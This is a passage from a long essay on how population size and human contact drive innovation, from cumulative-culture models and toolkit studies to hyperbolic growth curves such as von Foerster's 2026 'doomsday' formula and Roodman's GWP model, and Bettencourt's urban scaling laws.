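His explanation concerns learning more than invention. Each generation tries to copy its most skilled member, say the best net-maker. Copying is imperfect, so most learners end up worse than their model, but a few surpass it through luck or insight. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that at least one will do so. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 reply to Vaesen and colleagues, restate the formula. With L for the average loss in copying,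 S for the spread in learners' results and N for the number of people who learn from one another, it is

change in average skill per generation = S·(ln N + 0.577) − L

A skill survives if this is zero or more. If L is seven times S, survival takes about 620 people. For a harder skill, with L eight times S, it takes about 1,670. A society that suddenly shrinks from 2,000 people to 1,000 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

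Population has a much weaker effect here than in Kremer's model, because it enters through a logarithm. Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 helps as much as going from one million to two million. If the growth rate of technology rose only with the logarithm of population, a Malthusian population would grow double-exponentially, like computing power in Kurzweil's equations, but would never reach infinity at a finite date. Evidence that larger groups keep better tools therefore doesn't establish that technology's growth rate is proportional to population, as Kremer's simple version requires.

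Vaesen and colleagues dispute both the facts and the model. According to them, bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. The points were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against a rough surface. Tasmanians later made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all harder to make. If Tasmanians had lost their most difficult skills because the pool of learners shrank, bone points should not have been what they lost. Henrich and colleagues deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper and argued that little depends on it. Until someone answers the objection, Tasmania is weak evidence for technological loss. Kremer's claim of slower progress survives, even if Tasmanians lacked boomerangs because they never had them.

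The dispute about the model is over whom people copy. Vaesen and colleagues note that the effect of population vanishes if children learn only from their parents or copy whatever is most common, and they cite field studies in which hunter-gatherers learn mainly from parents. Henrich and colleagues reply that people usually start with their parents and later turn to experts. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, report learning most skills from a parent, but young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. If people copy the best only a fraction of the time, the right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by that fraction. Skills then change more slowly, but the population needed to keep them stays the same. The effect of population vanishes only when the fraction is zero, so the reply is convincing on this point.

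### Counting tools

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the effect in the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups at the time of Western contact. They counted the types of tools and the working parts in each type. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16. Groups with more people had more types of tools and more complex ones.

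A larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same among 40 societies of farmers and herders. With population and tools both measured on logarithmic scales, differences in population statistically accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. The risk of food shortages, the main rival explanation, did not account for significantly more of the variation. Among North American hunter-gatherers, however, *Tool use as adaptation* reports that richer toolkits went with greater environmental risk, perhaps because specialised tools protect people against failed hunts and harvests.

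Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population alongside at least one other possible cause. Only two supported population as a cause: Kline and Boyd's study and a study of 45 food-producing societies. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six negative studies reused much the same data, and that one contained no statistical test. They also dispute the population figures. For 15 Californian groups, they compared the source behind most of the negative results with an older survey of census estimates, and the two agreed on only one group. For the North Foothills Yokuts, one source gave a population of 360 and the other gave 3,900.

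Their more important objection is that the theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge, which can be far larger than a tribe. Many of these Californian groups traded baskets, obsidian and bows, and some used a common shell currency. Comparing each group's toolkit with its own population is like expecting a small American town to have fewer kinds of tools than New York. This is a good reason to discount the negative studies, but it isn't evidence for the theory. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since its defenders can blame any failure on unmeasured contact with the neighbours. And the positive studies still leave the direction of causation unclear, because better fishing gear can allow an island to feed more people.

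### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid that problem by setting the size of each group. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game over 15 rounds. The net was harder to draw but earned more. Larger groups were more likely to retain both skills and to improve on them.

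*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a single player had an 80% chance of ending up with the simple arrowhead. A group of two would then contain at least one net-maker 36% of the time, a group of four 59%, a group of eight 83% and a group of 16 97%, even if nobody learned from the others. The actual results did not differ significantly from these percentages. Individual players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but that difference could easily have been luck (P = 0.11).

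The experiment thus provides little evidence that people in larger groups become more skilled. But it illustrates Kremer's premise, which requires only that each person's chance of success not fall as the group grows. One successful net-maker is enough if everyone else can use or copy the net.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people make good use of the extra examples. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and found that larger groups helped. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Those with more predecessors had better planes to learn from, but flight distances improved over the generations only when participants saw just one predecessor's work.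 Comparing several designs may have overloaded their memory.

How people are connected also affects what they invent. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, placed volunteers alongside computer-controlled learners and asked them to build virtual artefacts. Groups produced the most complex artefacts when they were large and only partially connected, probably because people who can all see one another's work tend to settle on the same design, while separate subgroups try different designs and can combine them later. Two populations of the same size may therefore invent at different rates, which a single number p cannot capture.

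## Does history follow a curve that reaches infinity?

A single number for population leaves out the connections between people, but anyone who wants to compare the population-technology loop with the whole of history has little else to work with. The usual method is to find a curve that passes through the estimates of world population, or of world output, and see where it leads. Many researchers have used the curve that comes from this equation:

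dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population or the economy, t is time in years and s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the yearly growth rate, s·y^B, so B describes how strongly the growth rate depends on size. When B is 0, growth is exponential. When B is 0.5, doubling the size raises the growth rate by 41%. In Kremer's simple model, B is 1.

### Why any B above zero leads to infinity

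To solve the equation, put everything that involves y on one side:

y^(−1−B) dy = s dt

Integrating from a starting size y₀ at time zero gives

(y₀^(−B) − y^(−B)) / B = s·t

and rearranging gives the size at any later time:

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

If B is above zero, the expression in brackets starts out positive and shrinks by s·B every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date. The exponent −1/B is negative, so calculating y on that date means dividing by zero. A smaller B makes the date later, but there is still a date. If B is below zero, the bracket grows instead, the growth rate falls as y rises, and there is no singularity.

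The bracket reaches zero when t = y₀^(−B) / (s·B). The growth rate at the start, g, equals s·y₀^B, so this simplifies to

time left = 1 / (B·g)

World population was growing by about 2% a year in 1960. With B at 1, the time left before the singularity was 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years, which puts it in 2010. With B at 0.5, it would have been 100 years. The same calculation explains why Kremer's figures for 1500 lead to infinity around 1900.

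If the curve described the world exactly, people in different centuries who calculated when it would reach infinity would all get the same date. When the calculated date keeps moving later, growth isn't speeding up as fast as the curve requires.

### Friday 13 November 2026

The most famous of these dates came from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. In *Doomsday*, they started from the biologists' model in which fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until competition stops them. They argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole becomes one player in a two-person game against nature. A larger population could then make survival easier, so the growth rate would rise with the population.

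They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1960, after discarding any that seemed to copy another. Their fitted formula was

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ (tau) is the number of years left before the singularity. This corresponds to a B of 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The formula typically missed their estimates by about 7%. It put the singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years.

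The decimal .87 falls on 13 November, a Friday in 2026 and von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke. The error margin doesn't support such precision. In another of the paper's jokes, von Foerster and colleagues ran the formula backwards and found a population of one about 200 billion years ago, more than eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it.

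The next table compares the formula with later estimates. The estimates up to 1980 are Kremer's, and the last comes from Hart (2026), in *News just in*.

| Year | Population by the formula (millions) | Estimated population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 170 |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 |
| 1800 | 833 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,625 |
| 1950 | 2,432 | 2,516 |
| 1980 | 3,969 | 4,450 |
| 2022 | 37,300 | 8,000 |

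The formula gives little more than half of Kremer's figure for the year 1. A single miss that large would have pushed the typical error above 7%, so the 1960 paper must have used a much lower estimate for the ancient world. The close fit over two thousand years therefore depended partly on the particular set of guesses it used.

The formula predicted population well for about three decades after its publication. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also dates the break to the 1990s. The formula's growth rate was already too high in 1980, at 2.1% a year compared with an actual 1.8%. Population was still 12% above the prediction that year because it had grown faster than expected in the preceding decades. Total population changes slowly, so a curve can keep matching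 the total long after it stops matching the growth rate. By 2016, Shendruk notes, the formula implied that population was doubling every five years.

According to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, there were about 8.3 billion people when the date came, and demographers in dozens of countries were worrying about too few births. Hart points out that the population took 48 years to grow from two billion to four billion and another 48 to reach eight billion. Equal doubling times mean exponential growth at most, and the growth rate is still falling.

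*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) responds to Javier Birchenall's "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", a reflection in *Science*, which had also published the original doomsday paper. According to Rocha, Birchenall recalls the paper's innovative model, early successes and eventual failure, but overlooks its tongue-in-cheek tone. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless a stationary model was and to persuade people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did.

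Von Foerster and colleagues end their paper by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by halving the birth rate and cutting the average family to just over two children. Hart reports that births have since fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people a year, and that women now have 2.2 children on average. In Gibbs, Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, in which more people always means faster growth. The text does consider smaller families, but von Foerster and colleagues expected them to require something like legislation or heavy taxes, and thought the task would be extraordinarily difficult.

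### Roodman's model of world output

Population no longer follows the curve, but the economy might. Output can keep accelerating after population slows if richer societies put more of their resources into research. In 2001, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted the same kind of curve to both world output and population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that papers of this type usually describe their methods imprecisely and give no standard errors. He suspects that even von Foerster and colleagues chose their date somewhat informally before fitting the rest of the formula.

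David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, wanted a version whose errors he could measure. His series for GWP begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Informally, his equation is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ (delta) allows for steady losses, such as tools wearing out or people forgetting skills. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars, and their effects accumulate. An epidemic leaves a smaller economy, which grows more slowly and so delays later inventions. Roodman modeled these accumulating effects with mathematics that financial economists use to price options.

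Roodman's less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), shows twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In one, output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, and in some it still hasn't by 5000 CE. The actual record runs close to the middle of a larger set of simulations. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05). When the model starts from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way.

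Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the singularity possible without making it inevitable. Instead, in the fitted model, the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69. That figure holds only if the equation is correct and stays correct, so it isn't a real-world probability.

He doesn't dismiss the result, because ordinary economic assumptions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains four units instead of one and goes from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. In the next generation, each input would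 rise sevenfold, to 42, and output would rise 49-fold.

The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates however large output becomes, so its steady growth is an assumption. Roodman argues that over thousands of years it makes more sense to let output affect every input, and models built that way nearly always explode or decay.

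#### How well the model fits

The date of 2047 is hard to reconcile with recent growth. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.6% a year. With B at 0.55, the time left from 2019 is 1/(0.55 × 0.036), or about 50 years, which puts the singularity in the late 2060s. A singularity in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. The fitted curve matches the size of the world economy much better than its growth rate, just as von Foerster's formula matched the population of 1980.

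The projected date has also moved later. When Roodman ended the same series in 2000, the median explosion came in 2031. Adding 19 more years of data moved it to 2047.

Roodman found the same problem with his own test. He fitted the model only to data before a given date, then compared its simulations of what would come next with what happened. GWP in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations based on earlier data. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the earlier data by then included the start of the industrial revolution. All four figures from 1990 onwards were low. If departures from the curve were random, high and low figures should be mixed. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

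The model does much worse on income per person. Roodman fitted it to average world income and to income in France, which he chose to represent the most productive economies because its records go back a long way. In both cases the median simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BCE. Average income barely moved for thousands of years and then rose suddenly, and one smooth curve can't easily fit both periods. The case for a hyperbola therefore concerns the total size of the economy, and we can infer little from it about how well people lived.

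### One curve or several eras

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson instead modelled output over two million years as the sum of several exponential curves, which correspond roughly to toolmaking, farming and industry. Each curve was present from the beginning, but the faster-growing ones started so small that they took a long time to noticeably affect the total.

Suppose an economy has a slow sector of size 1,000 that doubles every 1,000 years and a fast sector of size 1 that doubles every 100. For centuries the fast sector is too small to notice. After about 1,100 years it overtakes the slow one, and total growth climbs from 0.07% a year towards 0.7% and stays there. The growth rate rises tenfold even though each sector grows at a constant rate. The total can't grow faster than its fastest sector, so it never reaches infinity.

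Hanson's forecast is only slightly less extreme than Roodman's, however. He noticed that the economy doubled much faster in each era than in the one before, and extrapolated to a new era in which it would double in days. Roodman points out that an endless series of eras, each shorter than the last, would produce a singularity after all. But Hanson's extrapolation rests on only two or three past transitions.

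Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed this debate, thinks a few distinct transitions may explain history as well as a smooth hyperbola does. He would be surprised if an equation with a handful of constants covered foragers, farmers and factory workers. Foragers who move from camp to camp can't accumulate much capital. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, and organised research played almost no part in their growth. Each way of life may have had its own limit on growth, with irregular growth below that limit.

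Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to only the population estimates up to 1700. The exponent came out between −0.2 and 0.5, so he couldn't rule out zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. He put little weight even on that result because he considers the early data so poor.

Roodman replied that much of this critique was aimed at Kremer's version, in which B equals one, whereas a singularity depends on whether B exceeds zero. He also asked how anyone could tell which description fits better, since any curve fits the data if its errors can take any form. A fair comparison therefore needs a theory of the errors. For example, an S-curve that levelled off in 1950 would be too low in every later year, and that pattern would count against it. Hanson's model has no such theory, and nobody has derived his eras from a simple equation for how one leads to the next. But Roodman found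 it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and that the episodes may all be over.

He is right about the mathematics, but forecasts still depend heavily on the size of B. If the economy is growing by 3.6% a year, the curve reaches infinity in 28 years with a B of 1, 50 years with a B of 0.55, and 278 years with a B of 0.1. Garfinkel's range for B in the centuries before 1700 includes zero and comes close to Roodman's estimate. The early data therefore can't show whether B exceeds zero, and the later data contain one enormous acceleration, which a single transition would explain as well as a positive B would.

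### Where the ancient figures come from

Better curve fitting can't make up for missing records. China and Rome held censuses in ancient times, but for most places and periods scholars multiply an area by the population density they think a way of life could support there. The ecologist Edward Deevey took 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land in 300,000 BCE, assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre, and got a world population of one million. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed density, and mistakes can go uncorrected for years. Hanson preferred a 1984 estimate of half a million people for a still earlier period. Roodman checked the calculation behind it, 34.5 million square kilometres at 0.28 people each, and got 9.65 million.

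Published population series rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's figures. A database that climate researchers use gives its population estimates an uncertainty of ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

Estimates of output add further assumptions. The economist Angus Maddison estimated world income per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumed Maddison's subsistence level of $400. For dates in between, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. Ancient GWP is therefore population multiplied by an income per person that hardly changes, so it provides little independent evidence for the curve.

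The method can also get the direction of change wrong. In Roodman's series, average income falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think the survivors in Europe became richer. Brad DeLong, who produced the first million-year series for GWP, instead inferred income from how fast population was growing. He estimated that income per person rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

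Roodman tested how much such errors matter. Lowering every figure in line with its uncertainty moved the median date of the explosion to 2050, and raising every figure moved it to 2043. His choices of starting point and modern data mattered more. When he extended the series back to 1 million BCE and used annual figures after 1950, the median date moved to 2060, and 97.8% of the simulated histories that began a million years ago never took off.

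But a mistake in a single figure can change the shape of the curve, so moving all the figures up or down together doesn't address Garfinkel's worry. Kremer and Roodman took most of their early population figures from the same source, which gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these numbers, population growth clearly accelerated, from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% a year afterwards. If the true population in the year 1 was 255 million, which is 50% higher and well within the 75% margin, growth instead slowed from 0.042% to 0.034% a year.

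Growth was much faster after 1500, but Garfinkel thinks part of the increase came from a one-off event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. The difference between growth in 1500 and growth in 1950 is larger than any plausible error in the data. But the data can't show whether growth had been speeding up all along or took off late.

### What a good fit says about the future

A curve can fit the past without explaining it. Von Foerster's formula described population well because, for most of history, extra food meant more children. Roodman notes that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, eight years after von Foerster's paper appeared, and then fell by half as families became smaller. No one could have predicted this from the previous two thousand years of population totals, because the link between food and children had held throughout that time.

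Johansen and Sornette suggest reading a singularity as a sign that a system is approaching an abrupt change of regime, as water does just before it boils. Population growth had to change before 2026, and it did, but the change began almost sixty years before that date and was gradual.

Roodman points out that inventions take time to spread, so world output can't become infinite. It could still grow far beyond today's level, and he considers AI the most plausible cause. In another of his simulations, the economy uses up natural resources as it grows. Output accelerates for centuries, much as it does in the historical record and would before a boom, then collapses when the resources run out.

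The long record is therefore better evidence against confident forecasts than for them. It supports Davidson's conclusion that economists have no strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100. But it gives no better support to predictions of explosive growth by the 2040s, because the curve's estimated date depends on doubtful figures and has been moving later.

If someone gives the hyperbola a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right and ordinary growth the rest, their average forecast for output in 2100 is still infinite, because a thousandth of infinity is infinity. Roodman has acknowledged this effect and treats it as grounds for taking extreme outcomes more seriously. The probability that growth will pass some threshold, such as 30% a year, by a given date is more informative than the average.

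We can't estimate the probability of explosive growth from history alone. It depends on whether a bigger economy still produces proportionally more invention, now that it no longer leads to more people. The slow growth since 1990 suggests that this link has weakened, and anyone who forecasts explosive growth has to explain what would restore it.

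## Cities as social reactors

World population growth has slowed since 1968, but people have kept moving into cities. If Kuznets was right that closer contact makes each person more inventive, crowding could keep speeding up invention after the population levels off. Luís Bettencourt has tried to measure and explain this effect. *The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (Bettencourt, 2013) compares a city to a star, because a larger city brings people closer together and each person produces more, much as a star with more mass gives off more energy per tonne.

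Bettencourt calls cities "social reactors" because, he argues, they use energy to bring people into contact. He argues that city streets resemble rivers and blood vessels only in form, since those probably evolved to waste as little energy as possible. The Social Reactors Project at the University of Colorado Boulder applies the term to every kind of settlement, down to hunter-gatherer camps.

### What more than doubles when a city doubles

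Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected figures for hundreds of cities in the United States, Europe and China and fitted each set with the formula

Y = Y₀·N^β

N is a city's population, Y is a total such as its wages or its length of cable, and Y₀ is a constant that is the same for all the cities. The exponent β (beta) describes how Y changes with population. If β is 1, a city with twice the population has twice the total, so the amount per person is the same. If β is above 1, the amount per person is higher in larger cities, which is called superlinear scaling. The team defined cities by their labour markets, so a US city includes the suburbs whose residents commute into it.

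| Quantity | Cities and date | Exponent | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 331 US, 2001 | 1.27 | +21% |
| New AIDS cases | 93 US, 2002–03 | 1.23 | +17% |
| Serious crimes | 287 US, 2003 | 1.16 | +12% |
| GDP | 295 Chinese, 2002 | 1.15 | +11% |
| Total wages | 361 US, 2002 | 1.12 | +9% |
| Homes | 316 US, 1990 | 1.00 | None |
| Electrical cable | 380 German, 2002 | 0.87 | −9% |
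| Road surface | 29 German, 2002 | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations | 318 US, 2001 | 0.77 | −15% |

The number of homes, jobs and other things that every person needs grows in proportion to a city's population. Infrastructure grows as population to the power of about 0.8, because more people share each road and cable. Wealth, invention, crime and infectious disease all depend on people meeting, and they grow as population to the power of about 1.2. Pedestrians also walk about 6% faster each time the population doubles, whereas larger animals have slower heartbeats.

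Population statistically accounts for 96% of the variation in total wages between US cities. This is weak evidence for superlinear scaling, because New York would pay far more in total wages than a small town even if everyone in the country earned the same. The relevant evidence is that the estimated exponent is 1.12 rather than 1, a much smaller effect that is harder to estimate reliably.

### From footsteps to an exponent

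In the 2013 model, Bettencourt derives the exponents from a trade-off between meeting people and the cost of reaching them. Suppose N people live on a land area A. The number of others that a person comes across while moving around is proportional to the density, N/A. If the average contact is worth something, each person gains G·N/A, where G combines the value of a contact with how much ground a person covers. Crossing the city costs an amount proportional to its width, or ε·A^(1/2), where ε (epsilon) is the cost of travelling a given distance. Bettencourt assumes that the city spreads until a newcomer's gain just covers the cost of reaching anyone in it:

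G·N/A = ε·A^(1/2)

Solving for A gives

A = (G/ε)^(2/3)·N^(2/3)

A city's land area therefore grows more slowly than its population. When the population doubles, the city covers 59% more land and its density rises by 26%. If people met at random across the whole city, total output would grow in proportion to N·(N/A), or N^(4/3), which is faster than it does in real cities.

In practice buildings take up much of the land, and people travel and meet along streets and other shared routes. Bettencourt assumes that a city adds just enough of this network to connect each new resident to the neighbours. The typical distance between neighbours is (A/N)^(1/2), so the area of the whole network, Aₙ, is proportional to

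N·(A/N)^(1/2) = N^(1/2)·A^(1/2)

Since A^(1/2) is proportional to N^(1/3), the network grows as N^(5/6). Contacts per person are proportional to N/Aₙ, or N^(1/6). If output is proportional to contacts, then

Y = G·N²/Aₙ, which is proportional to N^(7/6)

The remaining assumption is that G doesn't depend on city size, because people can put only so much effort into a day wherever they live.

Doubling a city's population multiplies its total output by 2^(7/6), or about 2.24, which is 12% more per person. People often quote 15%, and Bettencourt said 16% in a 2026 interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*. These figures seem to come from reading the exponent as a percentage. With an exponent of 1.15, a city with 1% more people has about 0.15% more output per person, and one with twice as many people has 11% more. A gain of 15% per doubling requires an exponent of 1.2, the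 round figure from 2007. Over the roughly ten doublings between a town of 10,000 and a city of 10 million, output per person rises 3.2-fold at 12% per doubling and 4.4-fold at 16%.

For roads in 415 US urban areas, Bettencourt measured an exponent of 0.849 ± 0.038, which agrees with the predicted 5/6. For output in 363 metropolitan areas he measured 1.126 ± 0.023, which is close to the predicted 7/6 (1.167) but below it by more than the margin of error. The 2007 estimate for patents is too high to match 7/6. The model gets the direction and rough size of the effect right, but a single exponent doesn't fit every social quantity.

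Bettencourt cites encouraging evidence from mobile-phone records in two European countries, where people in larger cities had more contacts, at about the predicted rate. The sixth in his formula comes from the geometry of people travelling along lines across flat ground, so it should change where distance matters less. He told Carroll that he had found exponents closer to 2 in networks on the internet. The model implies this if anyone can easily reach anyone else, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of people.

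### Output that feeds growth

A city that produces 12% more per person is richer, but nothing so far makes it grow faster. Bettencourt and colleagues supplied that step in 2007 by assuming that whatever a city produces beyond its upkeep goes into adding people. Let R be the yearly cost of maintaining one person and E the cost of adding one. Then

Y₀·N^β = R·N + E·(dN/dt)

Rearranging and dividing by N gives the growth rate of the population:

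growth rate = (Y₀/E)·N^(β−1) − R/E

If β is below 1, the first term shrinks as the city grows, until output just covers upkeep and growth stops. If β is 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, the growth rate itself rises with population.

Because upkeep is subtracted, a small gain in output per person has a larger proportional effect on growth. In the 2007 paper, E is roughly 20 years of upkeep, the time a person needs to become productive, so R/E is 5% a year. If the first term is 7%, the city grows by 2% a year. After the population doubles, the first term is 12% larger, at 7.9%, and growth is 2.9%. After another doubling, growth is 3.8%. Each doubling takes less time than the last, as in any hyperbolic growth, and in this example the formula gives an infinite population after about 150 years. The feedback also works in reverse. A city that produces less than its upkeep loses people,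 which lowers its output per person and makes it shrink faster.

Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a city would run short of resources before its population became infinite, and would then stagnate or collapse unless a major innovation changed the constants and started a new cycle. The new cycle begins with more people, so it has less time before its own singularity, in proportion to N^(1−β). By their rough estimate, a city of one million has about 50 years. With β = 1.2, a city of eight million would have about 33. A city can therefore keep growing only if major innovations come at ever shorter intervals.

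They found such a pattern in New York, where the population grew faster than exponentially in progressively shorter bursts, separated by brief slowdowns. They also cite Kurzweil's waves of technology and Kremer's population history as consistent with it. But the equation shows only that continued growth needs innovations. Y₀ and E stay fixed until something outside the equation changes them, and no term makes such a change more likely as the deadline approaches. In Kremer's model, by contrast, a larger population directly speeds up technological progress.

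In Detroit, the innovation didn't arrive in time. The city's population rose from about 286,000 in 1900 to 1.85 million in 1950 as carmakers gathered there, then fell to 714,000 by 2010 (Tan 2016, *A Generalized Population Dynamics Model of a City*). Tan's version of the growth equation lets output level off when a city floods the market with one kind of product. Tan also points out that a city can grow faster than exponentially only by attracting migrants, since births alone can't keep up. Those migrants can come from the countryside or other cities, but the world as a whole has no outside source of people, so we could infer little about humanity from even a correct growth equation for New York.

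### Monuments, coins and broken pots

If the exponents come from the geometry of moving and meeting, they should appear in societies without cars, factories or modern markets. Pre-Columbian Mexico is a good test because the first people to reach the Americas were hunter-gatherers, and their descendants invented cities independently. The archaeologist Scott Ortman had a detailed survey of settlements in the Basin of Mexico, made before Mexico City covered much of it. Bettencourt told Carroll that the scaling in these settlements matched that of modern cities.

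Output was harder to measure, since the Aztecs had no money in the modern sense and traded with cocoa beans and cloth. Ortman used monument construction instead, and it too rose faster than population. But monuments are an awkward substitute for output because rulers build temples where they live. A capital could command labour from elsewhere, so it might have more monuments per person even if its residents didn't produce more.

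Population estimates are uncertain too. Lobo, Bettencourt and colleagues (2019), in *Settlement scaling theory*, explain that archaeologists either count the remains of houses and multiply by a typical household size, or multiply a site's area by an assumed density. If they use one fixed density for all sites, estimated population is automatically proportional to area, and the estimates can't be used to test whether larger settlements were denser.

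The best ancient test concerns Roman Britain. Ortman, Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and measurement of intensive economic growth in a Roman imperial province*, estimated economic activity from the number of coins people lost, the weight of fine pottery they broke and the floor area of their houses, each per household per year. People who handle more money should lose more coins, and people who own more tableware should break more of it.

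The twelve estimated exponents span four centuries. Eight fell within one standard error of the predicted value, about as many as random error would leave there if the prediction were correct. If activity had been proportional to population, about four of the twelve estimates should have differed from 1 by more than one standard error, but eight did. The twelve tests are probably not independent, since a mistake in a town's population would affect several of them, but three such different kinds of physical remains are unlikely to share all their errors.

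The Roman study also found that the constant Y₀ rose from one period to the next for all three measures, so people in a settlement of a given size were getting richer. That growth came on top of any gains from living in larger towns, and the scaling law doesn't explain it.

### Where a city stops

The exponents depend on where researchers draw a city's limits. Suppose a city has one million residents and 200,000 commuters from the suburbs, and each person produces 40 units of output there. If the limits exclude the suburbs but the output figures include the commuters' work, output per resident comes to 48. The city looks 20% more productive, although nobody in it produces more than anyone else. Large cities tend to attract more commuters, so such mistakes could produce superlinear scaling on their own.

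Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, defined cities in England and Wales by combining small statistical units, and tried many different boundaries. Most indicators rose in proportion to population whichever boundaries they used. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) found that some quantities switch between superlinear and sublinear scaling, depending on whether a city is defined by its built-up area or by how people use it.

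Lobo and colleagues reply that a city's limits have to enclose the network of people who deal with one another every day, because that network is what the theory describes. Metropolitan areas based on commuting do this, but continuous built-up areas may not. They consider the problem much milder in archaeology, because most people in ancient towns worked at or near home and farmers rarely walked more than 4 km to their fields. Their reply is a fair answer to the finding that exponents vary, but a weaker one to Arcaute and colleagues, who included metropolitan areas among their definitions and still found mostly proportional growth. Bettencourt accepts that the exponent is somewhat lower and more uncertain in countries that one city dominates, citing Britain and London as an example.

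The model depends on larger cities being denser, which isn't universal either. *Global city densities* (Burger, Okie and colleagues) examined 933 cities worldwide. In half of the countries, land area rose with population to a power of about 5/6, but in the other half the power was indistinguishable from 1, which would mean that larger cities were no denser. In the United States, however, infrastructure in 857 metropolitan areas closely matched the theory from 1900 to 2015, although the exponents differed between regions (Burghardt, Uhl and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing urban scaling laws in the United States over 115 years*).

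The review *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) cites work by Leitão and colleagues showing that the estimated exponent can also change with the statistical method. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of population and output. It counts every city equally, so a town of 50,000 people influences the slope as much as a city of millions that is the same relative distance from the average. Giving each person equal weight instead would make the estimate depend heavily on a few giant cities.

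The curve might not be a power law. In *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities*, Arbesman, Kleinberg and Strogatz (2008) built a rival model in which a larger city gives people more contacts outside their own social circle. They showed that output proportional to N·log N can look like a power law with an exponent of 1.05. The difference hardly matters for describing cities, but it matters for the growth equation because a growth rate that rises only with the logarithm of population does not lead to a finite-time singularity.

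### One city over time

All these exponents come from comparing many cities at one date. Using them as a law of growth means assuming that a town of 100,000 people will resemble today's cities of a million once it has grown tenfold.

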